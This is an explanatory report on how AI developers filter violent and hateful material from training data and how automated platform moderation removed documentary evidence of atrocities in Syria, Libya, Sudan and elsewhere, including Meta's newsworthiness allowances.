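# Violent historical material in AI training data: filtering harm while keeping documentary and evidentiary value

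## What is filtered out of training data, and why can a record of violence be worth keeping?

Language models and image generators learn from very large collections of text and pictures, most of which developers copy from the public web. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of that learning, the model learns to predict the collection piece by piece. Before pretraining starts, developers remove much of what they have gathered, including spam, duplicates, pornography, private data, and a good deal of violent and hateful material. Some of the violent and hateful material is testimony, journalism or historical record.

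A pretraining filter is an automated rule or classifier that removes documents, or parts of them, before training. Training collections are too large for people to read, so the filter relies on a page's address, its vocabulary or its resemblance to pages that people have already labelled. An account of a killing can look much like a celebration of it on all three measures.

### From web crawl to training mix

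The usual starting point for training data is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that it contains around 250 billion pages collected since 2008, with 3 to 5 billion more added every month.

Few developers publish exactly how they process their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a family of open models. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents and extracted the text from each. They then used a blocklist of addresses to remove spam and adult sites, and mechanical rules to remove pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting copies and near-copies cut that to 9.7 billion. Classifiers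 (here, small models that sort documents) then assigned each page a topic and a quality score, which the developers used to decide how often the page would appear in the final mix. In one illustrative curve, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times.

Filters for violence and hate follow the same sequence. Checks on web addresses and words, which take little computation, tend to come early, and classifiers, which take more, tend to come late. But a record of violence can also be left out for reasons unrelated to violence. The Olmo team's chosen mix leans heavily towards science, mathematics and software, so a page of oral history may be dropped simply because of its subject. Privacy rules can have a similar effect. The team removed from its PDF collection any document that tied biographical, medical or location details to a particular person, unless it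 was of a type meant for the public. Under that rule a published memoir should be kept, but an unpublished witness statement might well be removed.

Web pages made up 76% of the Olmo mix and academic PDFs another 14%. Other models take in books and archives separately from web pages. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) reports that the developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, added books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, to test how far the model memorised book-like text. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes how researchers converted old newspapers, books and journals from the national library, mostly scans, into text for a Slovene model. A filter built for web pages may not be applied to scanned archives like these.

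### Three kinds of filter

A domain blocklist rejects every page from the websites it lists. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) applies one before analysing any page's content, so it would reject a collection of war-crimes documents hosted on a listed domain.

Word-list filters reject pages that contain listed words or phrases, but Albalak and colleagues note that it is often unclear how many matches should lead to rejection. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model for mobile phones, sets a maximum ratio of profane words to all words, so a few isolated matches do not remove a long page. A stricter rule could remove a witness's entire statement because it quotes the insults the killers shouted.

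A classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each document a score. *Apertus* (2025) describes one that scores web pages in nine languages for toxicity, roughly meaning abusive or hateful language. The developers then remove the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. They kept the same filters for the model's successor (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Text in languages with little data is not filtered this way, so a testimony in Kinyarwanda, which is not among the nine languages, would skip the scoring that the same testimony would get in French.

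### Why developers filter violence

The main worry is that a model will reproduce what it has learned. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 post about an early image generator, explains that without a filter the model would learn to produce graphic images on request, and might also produce them in response to innocuous requests. OpenAI preferred to remove too much rather than too little, because it is much easier to teach a model something later than to remove what it has already learned. OpenAI extended the filters for the next version, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists images of some hate symbols among the material removed, along with graphic violence and sexual content.

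Legal exposure is another reason to filter. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission asks them to describe how they keep illegal content out. It considers such measures advisable for terrorist content, for example, because a model could reproduce and spread it at scale. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to act against developers who publish no summary, and according to the Commission's *General FAQ* fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The penalty applies to the summary, so it does not make every violent document in a training collection unlawful.

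Developers may themselves blur the line between toxic and illegal content. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes the toxicity classifier of Apertus under the template's heading on illegal content. But a survivor's testimony can be lawful and still score as toxic.

People also have to look at this material. OpenAI needed human labellers to train its image filter, and it chose which pictures to show them partly to reduce the number of harmful ones they saw. Users who come across a graphic image have not agreed to see it either. Developers write far less about distress than about reproduction in their documents, but an image with historical worth can still distress the people who see it.

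Outsiders can't easily see how the largest companies weigh these reasons. By late 2026 the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish research group, had found 80 of the EU summaries and complained that much of the information was vague or incomplete. It could find none for another 46 models that it believed needed one. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summary for Apertus 1.5 a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and gives OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) a C+ and a D+. Most of the detailed public information about training filters therefore comes from open projects, and the companies behind the leading commercial models may well filter differently.

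### What a violent record is worth

Suppose militiamen massacre the people of a village and three records survive. One is a survivor's written testimony, which describes the killings in detail and repeats the killers' words. Another is a video that one of the killers filmed and posted online with a gloating caption. The third is a propaganda leaflet that praises the massacre and says the victims deserved it.

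Documentary value is the worth of material as a record of what happened, whether or not a court ever uses it. The testimony clearly has it, and so does the video, because it shows faces, weapons and the order of events, whatever its maker intended. The leaflet has some too. It is a poor guide to what took place in the village, but a historian studying how the killers justified themselves would almost certainly need it.

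Evidentiary value is narrower than documentary value. It is the worth of material as proof in an investigation or trial, and it depends on an unaltered copy of known origin. The killer's own video may be the most valuable evidence. In 2017 and 2018 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan accused of killing 33 people or ordering their deaths. The evidence for seven of the incidents came largely from videos on his own social media profiles and transcripts of them, according to Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues in a 2019 joint publication of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two organisations that work with human rights footage. They also describe a Swedish trial over the killing of seven captured Syrian soldiers. The court used Facebook and Twitter posts to establish when and where rebels had captured the men,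 and that the execution followed only 41 hours later. Prosecutors contacted Facebook to verify the metadata, the technical details stored with a post, without which a copy would have been weaker proof.

News value is the worth of material to people who need to know about events while they can still respond. On the day of a massacre, a video of it may be the first sign that anything has happened. Ten years later, the video's news value has mostly gone, though its worth as a record may have grown. An exception for news will therefore not always protect the same material as an exception for history.

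The three documents are still not equally safe to train on. Researchers who study filters distinguish toxic content, which promotes or enacts a harm, from topical content, which reports, analyses or teaches about it. The testimony is topical and the leaflet is toxic. The video is hard to classify because the killer's upload glorifies the act, while a human rights archive's copy of the same footage documents it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) classed 6.8% of pages in C4, a widely used cleaned extract of Common Crawl, as topical and 2.1% as toxic. At that ratio, a filter based on subject matter alone would remove about three useful pages for every harmful one.

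### Counting a filter's mistakes

In a set of ten documents that includes these three, a rule to remove whatever promotes the killing covers four: the leaflet, the killer's upload and two forum posts that call for more massacres. The other six are the testimony, two news reports, a court judgment, a textbook chapter and a memorial page.

A filter flags five documents: the leaflet, the video, one forum post, the testimony and the judgment. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, here three out of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the filter flags, here three out of four, or 75%. The testimony and the judgment are false removals, meaning that the rule, properly applied, would have kept them. The developer can make the same filter more cautious or more aggressive by changing the score at which it acts:

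| Setting | Flagged | Harmful among them | Precision | Recall | False removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 2 |
| Aggressive | 8 | 4 | 50% | 100% | 4 |

The aggressive setting catches every harmful document but also removes four of the six legitimate ones. Developers who worry mainly about what a model might reproduce tend to accept such losses. OpenAI favoured recall for DALL·E 2 and removed roughly 5% of its images, most of which, by its own account, broke no rule. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) lists historical facts among the useful information that filtering can lose, but it still scores each document in two ways and acts on the higher score to miss as little unsafe text as possible.

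A fixed quota causes false removals when it exceeds the share of pages that are toxic. *Towards Safer Pretraining* classed 3.9% of FineWeb, one of the web collections behind Apertus, as toxic. If that figure also held under the Apertus developers' definition, removing the top-scoring 5% would reach at most 78% precision, even with a perfect classifier, because there would be too few toxic pages to fill the quota. The two projects define toxicity differently, so this is only a rough guide, and actual error rates need measuring.

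All these figures also depend on the rule and on who applies it. Suppose the developer decides that the killer's video is a record worth keeping. The filter still flags the same five documents, but its precision falls to 40% and its false removals rise to three. If the rule instead bans every graphic description of killing, removing the testimony is correct under the rule, and a more accurate filter would remove it more reliably. Better classifiers can reduce false removals, but keeping material that the rule prohibits requires changing the rule or adding an exception.

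Social media platforms faced this problem before AI developers did. Their content moderation (removing, restricting or labelling what users post) came to rely on automated flagging, which shut down thousands of Syrian YouTube channels documenting human rights violations, as Al Jaloud and colleagues report. Platforms have also made exceptions for newsworthy, educational and documentary material, and there is now some evidence of how these worked. It is unclear how much of this experience applies to training data, since a training filter deletes a page from the developer's copy and leaves the original where it was. It is also unclear which exceptions have worked well enough to build into a filter.

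## What evidence of atrocities did automated moderation remove, and how much of it was lost?

Foreign journalists could rarely work in Syria during its civil war, so much of what outsiders know about the war comes from video that Syrians filmed and posted on YouTube. Some uploaders had no other copy. In the summer of 2017, YouTube changed how it searched for extremist material, and within weeks it had removed large collections of this footage.

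### YouTube in the summer of 2017

In June 2017 Google, which owns YouTube, announced that it would use machine learning to look for extremist videos directly. Until then YouTube had relied on users and a network of trusted monitors to report videos. An algorithm ranked the reports and people reviewed them. By 1 August YouTube was reporting that over 75% of the videos it had removed for violent extremism in the past month had come down before any person flagged them. Kayyali and Althaibani write in *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* that partners of WITNESS, a group that helps people film abuses, first told it about removals in July.

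The New York Times' *YouTube removes videos showing atrocities in Syria* describes an automated system aimed mainly at videos from the Islamic State (ISIS) and its sympathisers. YouTube could already close any channel that broke its rules three times in three months. Because the system also checked old videos, a group with a large archive could now reach that limit in a few days, for videos it had posted years apart.

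It is unclear how often a person made the final decision. A YouTube spokeswoman told the Times that most flagged videos still went to human reviewers, but that the software might remove some by itself. The company told the news site Middle East Eye that machines only flagged videos and trained specialists decided whether to remove them (*YouTube AI deletes war crime videos as 'extremist material'*).

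The Qasioun News Agency, an activist outlet with dozens of correspondents in Syria, lost its Arabic channel and more than 6,000 videos. The Violations Documentation Center, which Syrian human rights advocates founded in 2011, lost a channel with over 32,000 videos. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, lost about a dozen videos, including three non-graphic aerial recordings that the Pentagon had released. Some of Airwars' videos were also on US Central Command's own page, where they stayed up. An American journalist lost a video that had been evidence in the 2013 trial of Chelsea Manning, the source of a large leak of US documents.

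Much of this material was restored. Qasioun's channel reopened on appeal, according to Arab News' *History of Syria's war at risk as YouTube reins in content*. Airwars' videos returned with an over-18 restriction. The Violations Documentation Center recovered its videos, though its channel was still closed to the public when Kayyali and Althaibani wrote. Middle East Eye appealed over a video that appeared to show Egyptian soldiers carrying out extrajudicial killings, but YouTube upheld its decision.

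Only the person who posted a video could challenge its removal. Edwards points out in *YouTube Removals Threaten Evidence and the People that Provide it* that a civilian under siege or a reporter facing death threats is badly placed to do that. AFP reported in *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021) that YouTube's software erased the channel of Al-Mutez Billah, a citizen journalist, in 2017. The Islamic State had executed him for his work three years earlier, so nobody could get the channel restored.

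Accounts differ widely on how many channels YouTube closed. Middle East Eye reported dozens, The Intercept (2017) reported 900 groups and individuals, and Al Jaloud and colleagues reported thousands. The New Arab wrote that hundreds of thousands of videos had disappeared. The number of channels is a poor measure of the loss, because one of them, the Shaam News Network's, held nearly 400,000 videos.

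### The warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli

On 15 August 2017, during these removals, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued its first warrant for al-Werfalli, a commander in Libya's al-Saiqa Brigade. *And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant* (Irving, 2017) calls it the first ICC warrant to rest largely on evidence from social media.

The International Criminal Court's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) sets out seven incidents, each with its own footage. In one, al-Werfalli wears a T-shirt with the brigade's logo and shoots three kneeling men whose arms are tied. In another, he sweeps his left hand towards the ground, and five men shoot four captives. In the last, he reads out what he calls a decree, to be carried out on 17 July 2017, then gives the order to fire on one row of prisoners after another, and twenty people die. That recording appeared online on 23 July,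 the prosecutor applied for a warrant on 1 August, and the judges granted it two weeks later. In the footage, which his own side seems to have published, the judges could see his face, identify his unit and a date, and watch him give orders.

Besides the videos, the judges relied on witness interviews, internal orders and reports by outside organisations. For an arrest, they needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" the allegations. Irving notes that their decision gives no method for verifying the videos, and that a conviction would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. It is also uncertain who posted the videos. Al Jaloud and colleagues say they appeared on al-Werfalli's own profiles, but the warrant names Facebook for the first video and only "social media" for the others.

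Edwards reports that YouTube quickly removed the video of the four captives. The court still had the footage because investigators were following these killings as they happened and could save the videos in time, according to *Video Unavailable*, a 2020 Human Rights Watch report on platforms and war crimes. Investigators usually arrive years later, because the court acts only when national authorities have not.

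National courts also use such material. Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten cases in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden in which photographs and videos from social media helped prosecutors win convictions. Investigators have also nearly lost such evidence. Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public images, used online posts to link a Russian missile launcher to the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. When lawyers later asked for the posts, much of the material had gone offline, and the group spent a long time looking for other copies.

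### How much disappeared?

Between January 2007 and February 2020, Human Rights Watch reports linked to at least 5,396 items on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube as support for allegations of abuse. When staff tried the links again in April 2020, 619 of the items, or 11%, were unavailable. Researchers had already judged these items good enough to cite, and most of the reports were less than five years old.

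The largest count comes from the Syrian Archive, a Berlin project that collects footage of abuses by all sides. It identifies accounts that post human rights material, saves their posts on its own servers, and runs a monthly script to check whether the originals are still online.

| Date | YouTube videos unavailable | Share of those saved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 206,077 | not given | Al Jaloud and colleagues |
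| Early 2020 | about 270,000 (calculated from the share) | 16% of 1.7 million | TIME |
| June 2020 | 361,061 | 21% of 1,748,358 | Human Rights Watch |
| March 2021 | not given | almost 25% | AFP |

TIME's *These Tech Companies Managed to Eradicate ISIS Content* reports the early 2020 figure and notes that a large part of the missing videos had disappeared in 2017. The May 2019 total included 381 videos of air strikes on hospitals and other medical facilities. A sister project for Yemen found that 14% of its saved YouTube videos were unavailable in June 2020. Losses on Twitter were lower, at 12% of saved posts for Syria and 8% for Yemen. The Syrian Archive could not run the same test on Facebook, which restricts outside researchers' access to its data.

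Human Rights Watch's press release describes the 619 unavailable items as removed, but the body of the report is less definite. The error messages were vague, and users, rather than platforms, may have deleted some items or made them private. Some owners have good reason to do so. In 2015 the US-led coalition against the Islamic State posted a video of its planes bombing what it called a car-bomb factory near Mosul. An Iraqi man, Bassim Razzo, recognised the buildings as his home and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. The coalition took the video down in November 2016, after a journalist asked about it, and began removing all its air strike videos from YouTube two months later.

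A video that is no longer available online may still exist in an archive. The Syrian Archive can count a video as missing only if it has already saved a copy, so all 361,061 videos in its June 2020 figure still existed on its servers. The public had lost access to them, and investigators may also have lost data about the users who posted them, which a downloaded copy may not include. Two investigators told Human Rights Watch that they needed such data as well as the material itself.

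Each count also includes only the videos missing when it was made. By 2020, the non-profit that runs the Syrian Archive had helped to get 650,357 items reinstated across the platforms, well over the number of YouTube videos then missing from its Syrian collection. Many videos must therefore have gone offline and returned without appearing in the totals, and a video restored after three months may be too late to help a journalist or relief worker.

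Nobody has counted the material most likely to have been lost for good. YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020. Its automated systems had flagged 93% of them, and half of the flagged videos were removed before any user had seen them. Most of the removals were for spam or other violations, but about 950,000 were for graphic violence or for promoting violence and extremism. Outsiders cannot find out how many of those 950,000 videos showed a crime that nobody else had filmed.

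A copy of a removed video sometimes turns up by luck. In July 2019 Nick Waters of Bellingcat found an unusually clear video of a 2015 air strike in Yemen that killed at least 55 civilians. The video had been online for years, but by the day after he sent the link to a colleague, it was gone. YouTube would not give him a copy, but in 2020 he learned that the Yemeni project had one.

More recent figures are harder to compare with these. 7amleh, a group that campaigns for Palestinians' digital rights, documented 507 content removals or account restrictions in 2024, according to Mondoweiss' *YouTube and big tech censorship threatens global accountability, Palestinian rights groups say* (2025). That figure counts only known cases, with no total to compare it to, and covers far more than footage of violence.

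### When the moderators went home

On 16 March 2020 YouTube announced that, because of the Covid-19 pandemic, automated systems would start removing some content without human review. Facebook and Twitter also relied more on software. YouTube later acknowledged in a transparency report that it was removing more material that might not break its rules.

Jeff Deutch, a researcher at the Syrian Archive, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation in June 2020 that the rate of takedowns had roughly doubled since the start of the year, from 13% to 20%, in an article republished by the Taipei Times. Those percentages are shares of the whole archive, and they rose by about half. They are also hard to reconcile with the 16% that TIME reported for early 2020. The monthly pace may well have doubled, though. Based on the totals in the table, about 65,000 more videos disappeared between May 2019 and early 2020,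 then about 90,000 in the few months to June. These estimates use rounded figures, but they are consistent with YouTube's own admission.

YouTube removed more than a dozen videos by Baraa Razzouk, a 21-year-old student journalist in Idlib who had filmed protests, bombings and the opening of a health centre. It restored 17 after reporters asked about them, and said it had deleted them by mistake. Razzouk had not appealed through YouTube's process.

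Many mistaken removals are never appealed. According to Facebook figures cited by Human Rights Watch, the company removed 6.3 million items as terrorist propaganda from January to March 2020. It restored 22,900 of them after users appealed and another 199,200 without an appeal. An error rate based on appeals would therefore have missed about 90% of the errors that Facebook itself recognised.

### Why the videos disappeared

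The Pentagon recordings were clearly removed through classifier error, since no sensible reading of the rule covered them. Platforms trained their classifiers on material that moderators had marked as extremist, and they keep those collections secret. Dia Kayyali of WITNESS suspects that the collections consist mostly of extremist videos from the Middle East. A video of a bomb's aftermath, with an Arabic caption blaming ISIS, would then be hard for the software to distinguish from ISIS propaganda. Kayyali also worries that wrongly removed videos are added to the training data and lead to more wrongful removals. Facebook and YouTube both deny this.

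A company can also choose to tolerate more errors. Ahmad Qadi of 7amleh told Mondoweiss that platforms had lowered the confidence threshold for acting automatically on Arabic content from 80% to 25%. If he is right, platforms began acting on Arabic content with much less certainty that it broke their rules.

Human moderators make the same mistakes. In late 2019, Facebook's algorithms and some of its users flagged Eye on Alhasakah, a page with 50,000 followers that reported on the war in northern Syria. A moderator decided that the page was sharing violent videos in order to praise them, and banned it. Facebook restored the page about 12 weeks later, after TIME asked about it, and said the moderator had been wrong. During the ban, Airwars lost one of its main sources for the region. Middle East Eye's appeal, however, failed because reviewers looked at the video twice and decided that it did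 break the rules, so from YouTube's side there was no error to correct.

Platforms also remove evidence by matching uploads against known files. When a platform identifies a video as terrorist material, it can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and then block any upload with the same fingerprint. The largest technology companies share a database of these hashes, which held over 300,000 by July 2020. Human Rights Watch argues that smaller companies probably remove whatever matches because they can't afford to review each case. If one company wrongly identifies a video as terrorist material, many others may therefore remove it too.

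Even a correct hash match can lead to a mistaken removal. Facebook's rules allow some footage of violence when people share it to raise awareness of abuses, so they may allow one copy of a video and prohibit an identical one. A hash contains no information about who posted the file or why, so a killer's upload and a human rights group's identical copy both match. If the group has cut the video or added an explanation to it, the match may fail.

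When a platform penalises whole accounts, a few errors can remove every video on a channel. A classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless video in a thousand would still flag about six on a channel with 6,000 harmless videos, like Qasioun's. That is twice as many as YouTube needed to close the channel. On a channel with 32,000 harmless videos, it would flag about 32. The organisations with the largest archives therefore ran the greatest risk, however careful they were, and almost all the videos they lost had never been flagged by a classifier.

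### The channels that YouTube deleted under sanctions

In October 2025 YouTube deleted the channels of three Palestinian human rights groups: Al-Haq, the Al Mezan Center for Human Rights and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights. The deletions removed more than 700 videos, according to The Intercept (2025). They included testimony from Palestinians who described torture by Israeli forces, an investigation into the killing of the American journalist Shireen Abu Akleh, and a documentary about children killed on a beach by an Israeli strike.

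YouTube confirmed to The Intercept that it had deleted the three groups' accounts, after a review, because of US sanctions. No classifier was involved. The US government had imposed the sanctions in September because the groups had worked with the International Criminal Court on cases against Israeli officials. According to FIDH, an international federation to which all three belong, the sanctions block the groups' property under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from any transactions with them. YouTube's spokesman said that Google was committed to complying with "applicable sanctions and trade compliance laws".

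Whether the law required Google to remove the videos is disputed. Katherine Gallagher, a lawyer at the Center for Constitutional Rights in New York, argues that the statute behind the sanctions specifically exempts information, including documents and videos. In two other cases, federal judges had issued preliminary injunctions for people who argued that the ICC sanctions violated their right to free speech. Google did not publicly explain why it considered hosting the videos a prohibited service.

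The groups gave a different account of what YouTube told them. Al-Haq told The Intercept that YouTube had written that its content violated the guidelines, and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights described a similar notice. Al Mezan said it received no warning. An Al-Haq representative later told Mondoweiss that YouTube had said only that no account existed under the group's email address. Anyone classifying removals by the reasons given to users would probably have recorded at least two of these as content violations.

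An exception for documentary footage would not have saved the channels, because YouTube removed them based on who owned them. The groups' videos stayed online where other YouTube channels hosted them. Other copies survive on Facebook, Vimeo and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. But there is no full list of what YouTube deleted, and The Intercept found that many of the videos seemed to be unavailable anywhere else. Al-Haq said it would look for a host outside the United States.

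## Can a case-by-case newsworthiness allowance protect evidence?

In 2016 Facebook removed "Napalm Girl", a photograph of a naked girl running from a napalm attack and one of the best-known images of the Vietnam War. People around the world objected, and that October the company, now called Meta, began to let some posts stay up even though they broke a rule. According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, the photograph is visible on Facebook and Instagram today because of this newsworthiness allowance.

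The photograph broke Facebook's rule on nudity, whereas YouTube removed the Pentagon recordings by mistake. A newsworthiness allowance is meant for posts like the photograph, which do break a rule.

### How a post gets an allowance

Ordinary moderators cannot grant an allowance. Someone at Meta first has to escalate the post to specialist teams for review, and the content policy team then weighs the public interest against the risk of harm. The team asks whether the post reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, or expresses a view in a current political debate. It also considers whether the country is at war or holding an election, whether its press is free, and whether the post concerns politics or government. If leaving the post up risks physical, emotional or financial harm, Meta may remove it despite its news value. If a disturbing post stays up, Meta puts a warning screen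 over it and can restrict it to adults.

Anyone's post can qualify for a newsworthiness allowance. Facebook used to treat everything politicians posted as newsworthy, as Webb (2021) wrote for the advocacy group Media Matters, but Meta now says it doesn't presume that anyone's posts are newsworthy. A "narrow" allowance covers a single post, and a "scaled" one covers something that recurs in many posts, such as a phrase.

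The two considerations Meta puts first, imminent threats and current debates, concern news value more than documentary value, though its team can also weigh other circumstances.

### The video from Sudan

On 25 October 2021 the Sudanese army overthrew the civilian government and shut down the internet. The next day a Facebook user posted a video of a person lying beside a car with a severe head wound and a detached eye. People can be heard saying in Arabic that someone has been beaten and left in the street. The caption urged people to stand together and not to trust the military, and its hashtags referred to documenting military abuses.

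Meta's software flagged the video that day, and a moderator removed it because Facebook banned all videos showing dismemberment outside a medical setting. Meta also barred the user from posting anything new for 30 days. The user disputed the removal. The video reached Meta's specialists on 28 October, and they granted an allowance on 29 October. But staff had communicated the decision outside the usual system, and Meta did not restore the video until 2 December, 34 days later.

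Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, an outside body that makes binding rulings on individual posts and non-binding policy recommendations. The Board's *Sudan graphic video* decision approved the restoration, with a warning screen that kept out minors, and called the delay "extremely troubling". Experts had told the Board that social media became a crucial source of information once the army took over state media. Meta had argued that such a video could warn people nearby of danger. After five weeks, the video had lost most of its value as a warning, though it still documented what had happened.

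Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Graphic Video* (2022) calls the original removal an error, but the Board found that the moderator had applied the rule correctly. The introduction to Meta's policy on graphic content mentioned allowing posts that raise awareness of abuses, but neither the rule nor the internal guidance for moderators contained such an exception. If the Board was right, moderators would keep removing similar videos, and each one would need its own newsworthiness allowance.

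Meta rarely granted the allowance. It told the Oversight Board that it had granted 17 for graphic content in the 12 months to 8 March 2022, including the one for this video. The Board reported that Meta had removed 90.7 million items under the same policy in the first nine months of 2021. It thought it unlikely that only 17 posts in the world had deserved to stay up, and concluded that the allowance could not protect such material at scale. The Board also criticised Meta for never defining "newsworthy" and for not publishing the criteria that tell moderators when to escalate a post.

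The two figures give about 5.3 million removals for each allowance, but the removal figure is probably inflated. According to Meta's *Content actioned*, the company's published totals include photos and videos that it only covered with a warning, and removing one Facebook post with four photos counts as five items. If the 90.7 million comes from those totals, as seems likely, many of the items were never removed. The Board's conclusion still holds after a large correction. If Meta removed only a tenth of the 90.7 million, and one in 100,000 of those removed items deserved an allowance, there should still have been about 90 allowances in nine months.

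### How rare are allowances?

Meta has published four yearly counts, which cover all its rules and not only the one on graphic content:

| Year to 1 June | Allowances | For politicians | For everyone else | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 | 55 | not given |
| 2023 | 69 | 9 | 60 | 17 |
| 2024 | 32 | 14 | 18 | 6 |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 | 24 | 6 |

Each count came out in August. By late September 2026 Meta had added none for the year to June 2026.

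A witness or a local reporter would normally fall under "everyone else". Allowances for that group dropped from 60 to 18 in the year that the war in Gaza began, while the number for politicians rose. Politicians may post more newsworthy material, but their posts also attract attention, and a post that nobody at Meta notices cannot get an allowance. The drop could also have happened without Meta becoming stricter, because when it relaxes a rule, posts that used to break that rule no longer need an allowance.

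Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that Facebook removed 26,177 violent and graphic items in the European Union in the first half of 2025, 11,468 of them by automation. Even if all 44 allowances from the year to June 2025 had gone to graphic Facebook posts in the EU during those six months, Facebook would have removed about 595 items for each allowance. The true ratio must be higher, because the 44 allowances cover the whole world, every rule and a full year. Facebook also demoted 284,781 graphic items in the EU, showing them to fewer people without removing them.

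Such ratios show that Meta rarely uses the allowance, but not that it should have used it more often. The ratio would be just as lopsided if nearly all the removed items were gore posted to shock others. The number of allowances also doesn't equal the number of posts they protected, since one scaled allowance can cover many posts. To find out what was lost, someone would have to take a random sample of removed items and judge how many had documentary value.

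Meta's published error rates do not answer that question. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision across all policies of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. But the mistakes Meta counts are actions against posts that may not have broken its rules, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Removing the Sudan video would therefore probably count as correct, at least on the Board's reading of the rule.

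### The Armenian prisoners of war

Individual review worked much better for a video from the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan. In October 2022, a Facebook page that documented alleged Azerbaijani war crimes posted footage of soldiers pulling captives out of rubble. The soldiers' faces were hidden, but the captives' faces were visible. The caption described the captives as Armenian soldiers. Some were injured and others seemed to be dead. At the end, someone, perhaps the person filming, shouted abuse at an injured man and told him to stand.

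In May 2022 Meta began banning posts that reveal a prisoner of war's identity, even when the person posting condemns the prisoner's treatment. There were good reasons for the rule: the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners of war from insults and public curiosity, prisoners cannot meaningfully consent to being filmed, and exposure can lead to ostracism or violence against them and their families. The Oversight Board's *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023) points out that severe harm can follow even when someone shares the images to help.

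Meta weighed these dangers against what it knew about this conflict. It had no evidence that such videos were making the prisoners' treatment worse, and it saw international organisations using them to press Azerbaijan to stop the abuse. The video might also serve as evidence of war crimes. Meta granted an allowance within two days of the post. The Board agreed, noting that the footage could show that the men were alive and what condition they were in. The captors may have filmed the video themselves, but the page had shared it to expose them.

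In earlier cases Meta had also considered whether a prisoner was a senior commander, or whether publicity might help the prisoner, for instance because his family had reported him missing. A general exception for awareness-raising would make it hard to draw such distinctions and could expose people the rule exists to protect. The Oversight Board said it accepted case-by-case decisions here, after finding them inadequate for Sudan, because these risks were serious.

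How Meta enforces the two rules probably matters as much. Only specialist teams can decide that a post breaks the rule on prisoners of war. Under that rule, automation removes only copies or near copies of posts those teams have already judged, so any new post at risk of removal reaches people who can consider an allowance. Under the rule on graphic violence, software and ordinary moderators could remove the Sudan video by themselves, and specialists saw it only because the user objected.

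Even so, Meta found the Armenian video partly by chance. Its security staff were monitoring the conflict, saw the footage on Twitter and then identified it on Facebook. The page that posted it had fewer than 1,000 followers, and fewer than 100 people had viewed the post. Meta also meant to put a warning screen on every identical copy automatically, but technical and human errors prevented this, and staff added the screens by hand about a month later.

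Other posts still depend on someone noticing them. In April 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) published decisions on graphic posts from Mexico, Brazil and the war between Russia and Ukraine. Meta had reversed its original decisions only after the Board raised the cases. Meta's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) describes one of the posts, a video filmed after a gas truck exploded in Mexico City, in which a speaker explains why a bystander should not pour a bucket of water over people with burns.

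An allowance also does little to preserve evidence. It keeps a post public but creates no separate copy, so whoever runs the page can still delete the video. In the Armenian case, the Board asked Meta for a protocol for preserving evidence of atrocities and sharing it with investigators.

### Posts that no rule foresaw

The best reason to have an allowance is that rule-writers cannot anticipate every post. During protests in Colombia, news outlets shared a video of alleged police brutality in which a slur is audible in the background. Meta's hate speech rule prohibited the video, although the slur was not why people shared it. In Brazil, a member of parliament included a film clip with brief nudity when criticising the government's neglect of cinema. Meta allowed both. Rule-writers could add an exception for each case, but they would need to add more as other unexpected combinations appeared.

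The Oversight Board has continued to use the allowance in this way. It overturned Meta's removal of two posts about the conflict in Syria and ordered the company to restore them with a newsworthiness allowance. Meta's rules prohibited calls for violence against regular armies but permitted them against groups on its list of banned organisations, regardless of how either side behaved. The Board also recommended changing Meta's crisis policy so that the company could correct such imbalances more generally.

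But the argument does not fit most atrocity footage, which is predictable. Meta set up a crisis team immediately after the coup in Sudan, and the team saw reports of graphic violence surge when protests were most active. It had instructions to escalate requests to allow footage of abuses by the state. Meta has also granted an allowance for a video from the Ukrainian Defence Ministry that briefly shows a charred body, a common sight in war. The need for such decisions rises and falls with events. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content that breaks the rules rose from about 0.15% at the end of 2025 to about 0.20% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to "real world events".

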